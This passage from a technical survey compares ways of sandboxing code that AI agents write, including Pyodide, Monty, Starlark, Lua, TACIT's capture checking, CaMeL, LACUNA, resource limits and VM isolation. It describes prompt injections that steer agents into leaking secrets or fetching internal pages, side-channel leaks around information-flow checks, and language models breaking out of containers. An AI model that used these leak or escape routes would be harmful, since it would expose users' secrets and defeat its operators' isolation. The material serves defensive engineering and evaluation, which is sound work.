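Another approach is to run the ordinary Python interpreter where it cannot reach the host. WebAssembly is a compact code format that web browsers and some standalone runtimes can execute. A WebAssembly program can read and write only its own block of memory. It has no file or network access of its own and can call only the functions that the surrounding program supplies.

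Pyodide is CPython compiled to WebAssembly. Code in Pyodide can use reflection as freely as in ordinary Python, but the objects it finds belong to the copy of Python inside WebAssembly memory. A memory bug in CPython is also less serious there, because an attacker who used it to take control of the interpreter would still need a second flaw to escape WebAssembly.

Pyodide can also run much more existing code than Monty, including NumPy and pandas. Its main drawback is its start-up time, which was nearly three seconds in Pydantic's tests. Once running, it completed the ten commands in 35 ms.

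Pyodide's weak point is its connection to JavaScript. It is designed for web pages, so it lets Python code use JavaScript objects. In a browser, these can include the page's contents and functions for making network requests. A developer therefore has to restrict the JavaScript environment as well. For its speed test, Pydantic ran Pyodide in Deno, a JavaScript runtime that blocks access to files and the network unless the developer permits it.

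A developer can also put a small interpreter inside WebAssembly. In February 2026, Willison compiled Monty to WebAssembly and ran it directly in a browser and inside Pyodide. Pydantic now provides its own WebAssembly version, which runs in a separate thread in the browser or Node.js. Pydantic warns that a JavaScript engine crash or running out of memory can still affect the host.

*Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar combination with MicroPython, a version of Python for very small computers. Willison wanted safer plugins for Datasette, a data tool whose plugins normally run with all the application's permissions. The resulting package is an early test version, and Willison uses it to run code for an agent that works with Datasette.

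### Starlark and Lua

Small languages for running restricted code inside a larger program existed long before agents. The Bite Code newsletter *What's up Python?* compares Monty to Starlark because both let the host choose which features to expose, and suggests that Monty could replace Starlark.

Google designed Starlark to describe how to build software. It looks like Python, but its code cannot open files, use the network or read the clock unless the host provides a function that does so. Standard Starlark also has no `while` loops and forbids recursion, so every script eventually finishes, although one with large nested loops can still take a very long time.

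Because Starlark resembles Python, a model can write it with little explanation, but may also use classes, `try` blocks or ordinary imports, none of which Starlark has. The missing error handling is a particular problem for scripts that call host functions. If the third of 20 calls fails, the script cannot catch the error and continue, so the host would have to return failures as ordinary values.

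Lua is a more flexible language, common in games and web servers. Its standard functions come in separate libraries, and the host chooses which ones to load. If the host leaves out the libraries for files and operating-system commands, code has no direct way to use either.

Lua's main interpreter is written in C, which lacks Rust's memory checks. Its `load` function accepts compiled bytecode as well as source text by default. According to Lua's manual, malicious bytecode can crash the interpreter, so a host that runs untrusted code has to accept only source text. Coghlan's remark that Lua is hard to secure inside a host process also applies to Monty, although Monty has a better starting point.

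None of these small interpreters suits an agent that has to install packages, compile software or work through a real file system. For such jobs, Pydantic itself recommends a container or a virtual machine. An agent that only searches text and calls a few functions, like the one that questioned the supply contract, would rarely need the parts of the language that Monty leaves out, and models already write that language well.

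## Languages that can check permissions before code runs

An interpreter like Monty limits which functions a snippet can call, but not where their results can go. A snippet could therefore read a confidential contract with one permitted function and send it to the seller with another. Monty's optional type checker would not report an error, because the contract is a string and the message function accepts strings.

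Odersky and colleagues built TACIT to catch leaks like this before any code runs. TACIT is a REPL for Scala 3, a programming language whose types can record what code can do as well as what kind of data it handles. When an agent submits a snippet, the Scala compiler checks all of it, and the REPL runs it only if it passes. If it fails, the model receives the compiler's error message. The agent can be written in any language because it connects to TACIT through MCP, a common protocol for giving models tools.

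### Capture sets

In Scala, a capability is an ordinary value, such as an open file. A value's capture set is the list of capabilities it might still use. A number has an empty capture set. A function that writes to the file `out` has the capture set `{out}`, because anyone who can call the function can write to the file.

The capture set is part of the type:

```scala
(s: String) => s.toUpperCase    // type: String -> String
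(s: String) => out.write(s)     // type: String ->{out} Unit
```

The function that calls `toUpperCase` captures nothing, which makes it pure. It cannot print, write to a file or contact a server. The function that calls `write` has the file's name on its arrow. (`Unit` is Scala's type for a function that returns nothing useful.)

The compiler infers most capture sets, so the model rarely has to write one. Each set includes every capability that a value might use, even one it never uses in practice, so the compiler sometimes rejects harmless code. In terms of the reachability condition, the compiler uses types to work out which capabilities each value could reach, without running the code.

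### A file permission that leaves its block

To use a folder, code calls `requestFileSystem` and supplies a block of code. The permission ends when the block does. This program, slightly adapted from an example by Odersky and colleagues, tries to keep it for longer:

```scala
val late = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("report.txt").read()
}
late()
```

The block doesn't read the file. It returns a function that would read the file, and the last line calls that function after the permission has ended. The compiler rejects the program as follows:

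1. The inner function uses `fs`, so its type is `() ->{fs} String`. It takes no arguments, returns a string and captures `fs`.
2. The block returns this function, so `late` would need the same type.
3. `late` is outside the block, where `fs` doesn't exist, so its type cannot mention `fs`.
4. The compiler cannot leave `fs` out of the type, because the function still uses it. No valid type remains, and the program fails the check.

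In one test, an agent made this mistake when it tried to return a list of file handles from a block. The usual fix is to read the files inside the block and return their text, since a string captures nothing.

The compiler cannot check whether a path leads outside `/data`, so TACIT's library checks this when the code runs and raises an error if the path does.

### Secret text inside a wrapper

Returning text from a block is safe only if the text isn't secret. The host can therefore mark certain folders as secret, and TACIT returns the contents of their files inside a wrapper called `Classified`. Agent code has no way to take the text out. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the hidden text and wraps the result. `map` accepts only pure functions:

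```scala
val key = readClassified("secrets/key.txt")

key.map(text => text.length)        // accepted: gives a wrapped number
key.map(text => out.write(text))    // rejected: the function captures out
```

For the last line, the compiler reports that the capability `out` "cannot flow into capture set {}". An agent wrote nearly the same line during the experiments. Its output file was in a folder called `secrets`, so the agent may only have been trying to save its work. The compiler rejects the line regardless of intent, but the library provides `writeClassified`, which writes wrapped text only to secret files.

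Printing also requires a capability, so code cannot print from inside `map`. Code can print the wrapper itself, but the user's terminal then shows the wrapped text while the model receives only `Classified(****)`.

To do anything complicated with a secret, such as summarising it, the agent needs a model that can read it. TACIT's `chat` function sends wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, such as one running on the user's own computer, and wraps the reply. The cloud model can plan the summary of a secret incident report without seeing the report or the summary. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can calculate the length, but only the user sees the answer. The wrapper works much like the numbered handles described earlier, except that code can also compute with the wrapped text.

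### Safe mode

These checks would be useless if code could give a value a false type. Ordinary Scala allows this with an unchecked cast, which tells the compiler to treat a value as some other type, so a file-writing function could be passed off as a pure one. Reflection is also dangerous because it lets code find and call a method by name after the compiler has finished. Scala's *Safe Mode* calls such features essential in some situations but says they should not be available in agent-generated code.

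TACIT compiles every snippet in safe mode, a subset of Scala with these restrictions:

- Code may not use unchecked casts or unchecked pattern matches.
- It may not use the module `caps.unsafe`, which contains ways around capture checking.
- It may not use `@unchecked`, an annotation that turns off some of the compiler's checks.
- It may not use reflection at run time.
- The compiler must check capture sets, track every change to mutable data, and treat a possibly missing value as a separate type.
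- Code may use global objects and functions only if their own implementation is safe.

Library developers can exempt a module from these rules by marking it `@assumeSafe`. A cache, for example, might need this because it changes a hidden variable, though not the results callers get. Somebody then has to verify the module by hand, and a mistake would weaken the guarantee for every snippet that uses the module.

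Safe mode still allows errors, since any program might divide by zero or run out of memory. An error message could reveal a secret, so TACIT hides errors that occur inside `map`, which makes debugging harder. In one set of tests, a failed function would have returned an empty result to the user without alerting the model, so the instructions forbade the model from raising errors there.

The technology is also new. Scala introduced safe mode in version 3.8.3 as an experimental feature, and its documentation calls capture checking "still highly experimental and unstable". Researchers have produced computer-checked proofs for the core of capture checking, but not yet for safe mode as a whole. A compiler flaw could let a forbidden snippet run with all the access that the REPL's process has.

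### Testing TACIT

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would leak API keys and other secrets from a sample software project. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of ten prompt injections, some of which contained Scala code for reading the secret files. They also made 11 malicious requests, in which the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to be someone entitled to them. Each model went through all 131 trials in protected mode, where secrets came in the `Classified` wrapper, and again in unprotected mode, where they were plain strings.

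| Model and mode | Leaks in 120 injection trials | Leaks in 11 malicious requests | Trials without a leak | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, protected | 0 | 0 | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, unprotected | 0 | 2 | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, protected | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, unprotected | 3 | 8 | 91.6% | 88.3% |

A perfect score in protected mode is expected if the compiler works, because the test measured what the wrapper is designed to prevent. The attacks targeted the models, and Odersky and colleagues don't describe any attempt to find bugs in the compiler like the attempts Hack Monty participants made on Monty's interpreter. The completion rates are more informative, because they show that agents could still work with secrets they couldn't read. Protection probably didn't make Sonnet better at the tasks, though. Odersky and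 colleagues suggest that in unprotected mode it often ran out of time or turns, or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

They also compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on two benchmarks without attacks. In τ²-bench, an agent handles simulated customers of an airline or a shop. In SWE-bench Lite, it fixes bugs in real software. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary tool calls | TACIT |
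|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The gains on τ²-bench are small but appear in all six comparisons, each averaged over ten runs per task. Odersky and colleagues attribute them to types, which describe data more clearly, and to feedback from compiler errors. The loss on SWE-bench Lite is five of 300 bugs.

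Models handled Scala well, although they see it less often than Python. On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets failed to compile at first, depending on the model and domain, and those snippets needed an average of 1.06 to 1.39 retries. Many of the errors were unrelated to permissions. For instance, models often wrote prices with a plain dollar sign, which can introduce a variable inside a Scala string. Compiling a snippet took less than a second once the system had warmed up.

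### Leaks and mistakes that TACIT allows

Odersky and colleagues list three problems they did not try to solve, one of which is timing. A pure function can take longer for some secrets than for others, so anyone who can measure the delay might learn one bit about the secret. Code that repeated the measurement with different questions about the secret could presumably learn more.

External commands are a larger gap because the compiler has no more control over them than a restricted interpreter does. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding an operating-system sandbox where security is critical.

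The agent can also give a wrong answer, for example if the trusted model obeys an instruction hidden in the seller's contract.

TACIT also protects only what the host has marked as secret. If a customer list is in an ordinary folder, code receives it as a plain string and can print it.

### CaMeL's labels on data

CaMeL, a system Google introduced in 2025, tracks secrets while a program runs. A planning model turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source. Before a sensitive call, such as sending an email, the interpreter checks the labels and may block the call.

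The interpreter also has to track secrets that affect the output without appearing in it. Suppose a program sends an email saying "rich!" only if a bank balance is above some amount. The email doesn't contain the balance, but it reveals that the balance is above that amount. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that CaMeL blocks this email because the decision to send it depended on a secret.

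However, they found that CaMeL misses a related kind of leak. When code changes a variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, CaMeL labels the variable as secret. If the program skips that branch, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, even though the unchanged value reveals which way the decision went. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. It is hard to avoid when a system tracks only the code that runs, whereas a compiler can examine both branches. In TACIT, code can base a decision on a secret only inside `map`, where it cannot change outside variables.

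Garby and colleagues describe another leak, which comes from outside the interpreter. CaMeL runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries failed attempts, and whether an attempt fails can depend on a secret. Each attempt leaks only one bit, but repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

Odersky and colleagues' main objection to CaMeL is that a labelled value loses its label if it enters a model's conversation as text after the program finishes. The model can later copy that text into code as though it were public. This is mostly a problem in conversations with several turns, because CaMeL's planning model doesn't read untrusted data during a single run. They also point out that CaMeL, unlike TACIT, doesn't let programs define their own functions.

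Labels have an advantage when the right decision depends on something known only at run time, such as who will receive a message. Odersky and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary and suggest adding run-time checks to TACIT's library.

### LACUNA

TACIT checks snippets that an agent submits from outside. LACUNA, from many of the same researchers, lets a developer place a request to a model inside a Scala program. When the program reaches a request such as `agent[Int]("count the late invoices")`, a model writes code to produce the answer. The compiler checks that code as though the developer had written it there. In this example, the code must return a whole number, and it can use only the variables, functions and permissions available at that point.

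Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the compiler accepts or rejects each snippet as a whole. In one of their examples, the program has a balance of 100 and asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number. The model writes:

```scala
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"    // text, but the program expects a number
```

Python would subtract the money before detecting the wrong result, and a retry might subtract it again. LACUNA rejects both lines before either runs, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. The check cannot prevent every half-finished action, because a correct snippet can still fail midway, for example if a server stops responding.

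The model's code can also call `agent` again, and the compiler checks the new code in the same way. In TACIT, the cloud model has to write the function for `Classified`'s `map` without seeing the secret. In LACUNA, that function can have a trusted local model read the secret and then write more code. The local model's code must still be pure, so it can adapt to the secret's contents but can't send them anywhere.

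LACUNA was less successful than TACIT on τ²-bench. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, while an agent that used ordinary tool calls solved 90.0%. This gap of 14 percentage points is large, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA solved 29.1% and the tool-calling agent 33.2%. The compiler rejected 3.2% of Gemini's snippets for the retail tasks and 89% for the telecom tasks, where most turns made no progress.

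The difference from TACIT may be partly because in LACUNA the model writes more of the agent's control flow. Both models were also small and had reasoning turned off. In a separate test of difficult web-style research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of DeepSeek's snippets, and the agent needed an average of 0.7 retries per question.

### Scores on AgentDojo

Researchers have run CaMeL, TACIT and LACUNA on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools. It covers banking, office work, the messaging service Slack and travel. The table shows the percentage of user tasks that each system completed:

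| Model and domain | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| o4-mini-high, banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| o4-mini-high, office work | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| o4-mini-high, Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
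| o4-mini-high, travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's scores comparable to CaMeL's, which is fair for banking, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT was 28.5 points behind on office work and 21 points behind on Slack. CaMeL completed 1.4% of the travel tasks with one model and 74.3% with the other, so the low score seems to be a problem with that model.

Of roughly 1,900 attacks on each system, one succeeded against CaMeL, one against TACIT and eight against LACUNA. In the TACIT case, the attacker had planted praise for a different hotel in the reviews of the one the user wanted. The agent still booked the right hotel, but it quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack. Zhao and colleagues say LACUNA cannot stop an attacker from misusing a permission the task needs, and they regard their results as consistent with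 this.

### SWISH and Safe Haskell

Developers were checking strangers' code before running it long before they had agents. SWISH is a website where anyone can run programs in Prolog, a language in which a query consists of goals to prove, and rules break each goal into further goals. Wielemaker, Lager and Riguzzi (2015), in *SWISH*, explain that the server follows these rules before running a query and compares every goal it could reach with a whitelist. It refuses a query in three cases:

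- The server cannot work out which code a goal would run. For example, a query might read some text and then run that text as a goal.
- The query could reach a goal that isn't on the whitelist.
- The query calls a private part of another module.

When a goal is unlisted or unpredictable, the error message shows how the query would reach it.

In Haskell, a function's type shows whether it can read files or use the network, so code that must produce a plain number normally cannot do either. The language has a few ways around this rule, including the function `unsafePerformIO`. A compiler option turns on Safe Haskell, a subset of the language dating from 2012 that removes them.

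*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) points out that developers can use Safe Haskell to restrict an agent's code. The paper's own system, ELBA, has agents write Haskell. In one test, an agent compiled bibliographies, and the types allowed it to save only entries it had fetched from a trusted database. None of its 925 citations had false details, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

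Zhou and colleagues also compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using four newer models. With security policies, ELBA completed eight to ten of the 21 tasks and CaMeL completed four to six. Without policies, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. The models resisted every attack even without policies, so AgentDojo's standard attacks can no longer be used to test whether a defence works with models like these.

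The researchers therefore simulated a worse case, in which models always followed any malicious instruction they read. Policies reduced the attack success rate from 16–42%, depending on the model, to zero, but they also reduced the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

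## Limits on computing, and isolation outside the interpreter

A snippet can pass every permission check and still never finish. For example, `while True: pass` opens no files and reveals no secrets, but it occupies a processor core until something stops it. Other short snippets can fill the machine's memory, recurse until the process crashes, print gigabytes of text or run up a large bill for sub-model calls. A model can easily write such code by accident, for instance by getting a loop condition wrong.

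Pydantic's *Resource Limits* and Pydantic's *print()* describe how Monty deals with each problem. The parent process in this table is the host program that starts Monty's workers:

| Problem | Limit in Monty | Default | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless loop | Execution time per snippet | None | The interpreter, then the parent process |
| Huge value | Memory per session | None | The interpreter, then the worker's memory allocator |
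| Deep recursion | Nested function calls | 1,000 | The interpreter |
| Flood of output | Text the host collects | 10 MiB | The parent process |
| Too many host calls, including sub-model calls | Calls per session | 1,000 | The parent process |

The time limit counts only the time the interpreter spends running code. The clock pauses while the host answers a call, so a slow database doesn't use up the snippet's time. Without the limit on calls, a snippet could therefore repeat a refused call indefinitely. Sleeping doesn't count toward the time limit either. Each sleep can last up to ten seconds by default and uses one of the 1,000 calls, so a snippet could keep a session open for nearly three hours. The developer can set a lower total.

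Time limits also restart with every snippet. An agent with one second per snippet and 20 turns can use 20 seconds, so the host has to add up the time itself to limit the whole session.

To limit memory, Monty estimates the size of many results before creating them. The expression `'x' * 10**12` would need a terabyte, so it fails immediately if the session has a memory limit. Monty also checks lists and dictionaries as they grow.

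Recursion needs its own limit because each nested call can use part of the stack, a fixed area of memory, and a process that runs out of stack crashes. Code in Monty can catch a recursion error and continue, but it can't catch a time or memory error, which may stop the interpreter mid-operation and leave its data in a bad state. The host should discard the session after such an error, because Monty doesn't do so automatically.

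The limits on printed output described earlier, such as DSPy's 10,000 characters, keep the model's conversation short but may not protect the host. If the host collects a gigabyte of output before cutting it to 10,000 characters, it has already used the memory. Monty instead applies its 10 MiB limit as the output arrives.

### How sub-model calls multiply

A sub-model call costs money, and in some systems it can lead to more calls. The recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues can have an `rlm_query` function, which starts another REPL with its own model to work on part of a task. Code in that REPL can call `rlm_query` again. At the maximum depth, the function makes a single ordinary model call instead.

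Suppose the code in every REPL makes *b* calls, and there are *d* levels of calls. The total is

*N* = *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ = *b*(*b*ᵈ − 1) / (*b* − 1), for *b* > 1.

If *b* is 50, DSPy's default limit for one run, the total is 50 calls with one level, 2,550 with two and 127,550 with three, even though no single REPL exceeds its limit. Zhang and colleagues' instructions suggest about 200,000 characters per call. At that size, two levels would send 510 million characters.

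A shared budget prevents this. The host creates one counter for the user's whole request and reduces it before every sub-model call, at any depth:

```python
class CallBudget:
    def __init__(self, calls: int):
        self.left = calls

    def spend(self) -> None:
        if self.left == 0:
            raise RuntimeError("no sub-model calls left")
        self.left -= 1
```

If the counter starts at 200, drops by one with each call and never rises, there can be at most 200 calls, whatever *b* and *d* are. The counter has to be in the host, where the agent's code can't change it, and it needs a lock if several calls can run at once. Monty's own count doesn't replace it, because Monty counts each session separately and resets the count to zero when the host restores a saved session.

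With a shared counter, early parts of a task can use up the call budget before later parts start. Suppose a task makes 50 calls and each of those makes 50 more, so that each of the 50 branches uses 51 calls. If the host finishes one branch before starting the next, a budget of 200 runs out during the fourth branch, and the other 46 get no calls. The host could instead give each branch four calls, one to start it and three inside it. Because calls vary so much in size, a budget in tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) or in money controls cost better than a budget in calls.

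The host also needs a deadline for the whole run. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of Zhang and colleagues' experiments and found that models could get stuck making one sub-call after another when the recursion was deeper, and that single questions often took more than 700 seconds. Nearly all of that time would be spent waiting, which Monty's time limit doesn't count.

### Stopping code from inside and from outside

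An interpreter can enforce a limit only when it checks for it. Monty checks the clock every 256 instructions, but a single instruction can start a long sort or search. According to Pydantic's *Resource limits*, some of these operations check the clock only occasionally, and others run to the end without checking it.

Comparing nested values is an extreme case. Suppose a value is a pair, both halves of the pair are the same smaller pair, and so on for 40 levels. The value takes up very little memory because the halves are shared, but comparing two such values can require following 2⁴⁰ paths, about a trillion. Monty doesn't check its limits until the comparison ends, so the host has to stop the comparison from outside the interpreter.

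A parent process can do this by having the operating system kill the worker, which works even if the interpreter has stopped responding, but the session and all its variables are lost. Monty therefore uses both methods. The interpreter normally stops the code first and reports an error, and the parent kills the worker if the code is still running one second later. Memory also has a second, higher limit that ends the worker. Pydantic says the interpreter's own checks are meant to give ordinary programs clear errors and are "not the safety boundary".

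Developers have to turn on much of this protection. Monty sets no time or memory limit by default, and a local worker has no deadline, so an endless loop would keep running. Pydantic recommends setting a time limit and a deadline for untrusted code. It also recommends an operating-system memory limit, because Monty counts only the memory that the worker requests through its allocator.

Ordinary Python has no built-in time or memory limit for a snippet, so a developer has to rely on the parent process and the operating system. healeycodes' *Running Untrusted Python Code* combines a timeout in the parent with limits that Linux enforces. A version of this might look like:

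```python
import resource, subprocess, sys

def set_limits():
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_CPU, (2, 2))             # seconds of computing
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_AS, (500_000_000,) * 2)  # bytes of memory
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_FSIZE, (100_000,) * 2)   # bytes in any one file

with open("output.txt", "wb") as output:
    subprocess.run([sys.executable, "snippet.py"], stdout=output, stderr=output,
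                   env={}, preexec_fn=set_limits, timeout=5)
```

The five-second timeout also stops code that is only waiting. Output goes to a file, so the file-size limit caps how much the snippet can print. These limits don't prevent the snippet from accessing the user's files. The timeout kills only the process that the parent started, not other programs the snippet has launched.

### Why Monty moved into worker processes

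Monty originally ran inside the host's own process, where a crash in the interpreter could end the whole application. Between May and August 2026, Pydantic moved it into separate workers. Pydantic gave four reasons:

- If Monty crashes while parsing, type-checking or running code, only the worker dies.
- Pydantic can measure and limit memory accurately.
- The parent can kill the worker if the interpreter's time checks miss something.
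- One program can run many workers at once. Each needs as little as 2 MB before it runs any code.

Pydantic's *Pools* explains that Monty can never be fully protected from crashes caused by memory errors, such as running out of stack. Rust's safety checks don't prevent these crashes, because Rust is designed to end a program that cannot continue safely.

The workers also reduce what an attacker gains from a successful escape. The winner of the first Hack Monty round read an environment variable by exploiting a memory flaw that Pydantic identified as a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using an object's memory after discarding the object. Monty's workers now start with an empty environment, so the same flaw would no longer reveal that variable. But code that takes control of a worker might still find other secrets on the machine.

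### What an escape would reach

A separate process keeps escaped code out of the host's memory, but the worker normally runs as the same user as the host. Escaped code could therefore read that user's files, open network connections and start other programs. It could also send the parent false or enormous replies, so Pydantic has the parent treat every message from a worker as untrusted and discard any worker that breaks the rules for messages. A compromised worker could also see data from later sessions, because Monty reuses each worker up to 1,000 times by default. Pydantic recommends a new worker for every session when users don't trust each other.

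Operating-system filters can remove most of this access. On Linux, seccomp limits which system calls (requests to the kernel) a process can make, and Landlock limits which files it can open. A process cannot remove these restrictions once they are in place. The worker in the contract example needs little more than memory and a channel to its parent, so a filter could block files, network connections and other programs. Escaped code could then reach only what the filter permits, unless it exploited a flaw in the kernel.

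A container gives a group of processes their own view of files, other processes and the network, but they still share the host's kernel. Code that escapes from the interpreter can use everything in the container. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* notes that programs in one container can read the same files and connect to the same local ports, so each user should have a separate container. To reach the host, escaped code would need a flaw in the kernel or container software, or a configuration mistake. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could break out of containers to which the researchers had added known weaknesses, and that Claude Mythos Preview saturated the public benchmark.

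A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel gives access only to the virtual machine. To reach the host, code that exploits it would need a second flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues put each container inside a virtual machine so that a model that escaped its container would still be isolated. Docker also runs coding agents in small virtual machines and gives them full administrator rights inside. By default, the agent shares the user's current folder and can change the files there, so harmful code could damage a project without escaping. Docker also has a safer mode, where the agent can only read the original project and works on a private copy.

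Running the interpreter on a separate computer protects the agent's machine even if code escapes every other layer. Monty's workers can run this way, exchanging messages with the agent over a network. The separate machine should hold no credentials and have no connection to internal services, because escaped code could use them to reach other systems. The separation also keeps heavy computing from affecting the agent's machine. Even so, Pydantic limits code on its hosted service to 50 milliseconds of processor time per run and 20 MiB of memory per session.

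Pydantic warns that a remote worker may run ordinary Python with no restrictions, in which case the container or virtual machine around it has to provide all the protection.

### Scoring the contract agent's REPL

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, is a scale for comparing sandboxes. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and gives each one a strength score:

- 0: nothing enforces the restriction.
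- 1: the code can ignore the restriction or get around it.
- 2: software enforces the restriction, and code inside cannot bypass it, but the operator can change the settings.
- 3: the operating system's kernel enforces the restriction, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4: the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

If the contract agent's REPL, with its four host functions, ran in ordinary Python inside the host process, the known ways around Python's restrictions would limit it to a score of 0 or 1 on every layer that depends on them. Suppose instead that it runs in a local Monty worker with time and memory limits, and that the host logs every call. Scores based on the project's guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, would be roughly as follows:

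| Layer | Protection in the contract REPL | Monty, generous score | Monty, cautious score | Monty in a virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the host | An interpreter without host access | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Resource limits | Limits in the interpreter and parent process | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Files | No file access | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Network | No network access | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Secrets | The API key stays in the host | 4 | 2 | 4 |
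| Control of actions | The host checks every argument | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Records | The host logs every call | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the virtual machine has fixed amounts of memory and processor time, has no shared folders or network device, and communicates with the host only through a message channel.

The two scores for Monty differ because the guide is ambiguous about interpreters. It allows any isolation score from 0 to 4, and a 4 for files, network and secrets if all access goes through the host. But under its rules, no layer can be stronger than the isolation it depends on. The cautious score seems more realistic for a local worker, since an interpreter flaw would give code the user's ordinary access to files and the network. An even stricter reviewer could give isolation a 0, because without the interpreter only an ordinary process remains.

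The guide also turns these scores into ratings for seven threats. Even with the cautious scores, six would count as addressed, including data theft. The exception is escape, which requires an isolation score of at least 3. The rating for data theft is too optimistic, because the price memo from the earlier example could still leak through the agent's reply to the seller.

The scale is most useful for finding a weak layer behind a strong one. E2B, a service that runs agents' code in small virtual machines, scores 4 for isolation but only 1 for secrets, because code can read them from environment variables. According to georgebuilds, the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, which gives a false sense of security.

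The published product scores warrant some caution because nearly all of them come from documentation, not hands-on tests, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder. The project does provide a program that developers can run inside a sandbox to check its protections. The article also criticises the scale for leaving out what happens after a sandbox fails, such as whether the system automatically replaces stolen credentials.

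## The functions that are let through

Putting the contract agent's REPL in a virtual machine raised most of its scores on the sandbox scale to 4, but its score for control of actions stayed at 2. Isolation can't raise that score, because code can call the functions the developer gave it without escaping the virtual machine. For example, code in a REPL with no file or network access can still delete customer accounts if the developer provided a function for that.

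Developers can approve functions more safely by asking what a hostile caller could make each one do, alone or together with the functions already in the REPL. They tend instead to approve functions one at a time, thinking of what they want the model to do with each.

### The confused deputy

A host function runs with the host's permissions but takes its arguments from untrusted code. If that code can make the function misuse those permissions, the function is a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote its owner's billing records.

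Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells that story slightly differently from the later Habitat Chronicles version. In Hardy's account, the compiler needed to write usage statistics to a file in the same folder as the billing file, but didn't need to write to the billing file itself. The company, Tymshare, had given it permission to write anywhere in that folder.

Hardy considers several ways the compiler could have checked the file name a customer supplied, and rejects them all. The compiler couldn't refuse every name in another folder, because customers had good reasons to send output to other folders. It couldn't refuse every name in its own folder either, because some people were entitled to write there. A list of sensitive files would have needed a new entry whenever somebody created another sensitive file.

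Tymshare then let a program state whether it was using its own permission or its caller's, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained 14 "ands" and "ors". Hardy concluded that the customer should hand over a capability for the output file instead of its name.

### A function that fetches web pages

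Suppose a company wants an agent to compare products on suppliers' websites. The REPL has no network access, so the developer adds a host function:

```python
def fetch_page(url: str) -> str:
    return requests.get(url, timeout=10).text
```

The function takes a string and returns a string. But it runs on a machine inside the company's network, where it can open pages that nobody outside can:

```python
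fetch_page("https://supplier.example/pumps")     # what the developer had in mind
fetch_page("http://payroll.example/salaries")    # an internal site
```

A company's payroll site might not require a password, because only the company's own machines can connect to it. A supplier who guessed the site's address could hide an instruction in a product page, and an agent that read the page might then fetch the salaries with its next snippet. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make a request that the attacker couldn't make directly. It works here because the caller chooses the address and the request comes from a host on the company's network.

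Checking the address is about as difficult as checking the compiler's file names. A denylist of internal sites would need a new entry for every new internal site. The function could instead look up the site's IP address and refuse the request if that address is internal, but the domain's owner controls the result of the lookup and can change it between the check and the request. The function therefore has to connect to the exact IP address it checked, and repeat the check for every redirect.

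A simpler design is for the function to take a supplier's name and look up the web address in a table that the developer wrote. If the agent needs the whole web, the host can send the agent's requests from a separate machine that can connect only to the public internet. The agent's code could then fetch only pages that anyone could fetch, though it could still leak private text by putting it in the addresses it requests, as with any general `fetch(url)` function.

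### CVE-2026-2654

A smolagents developer can create the same problem without writing a function, by adding the web library `requests` to the list of modules that code may import. NVD's *CVE-2026-2654 Detail* (2026) describes server-side request forgery through `requests.get` and `requests.post` in the local interpreter of smolagents 1.24.0. According to the entry, published on 18 February, attack code was already public and Hugging Face had not responded to an early report.

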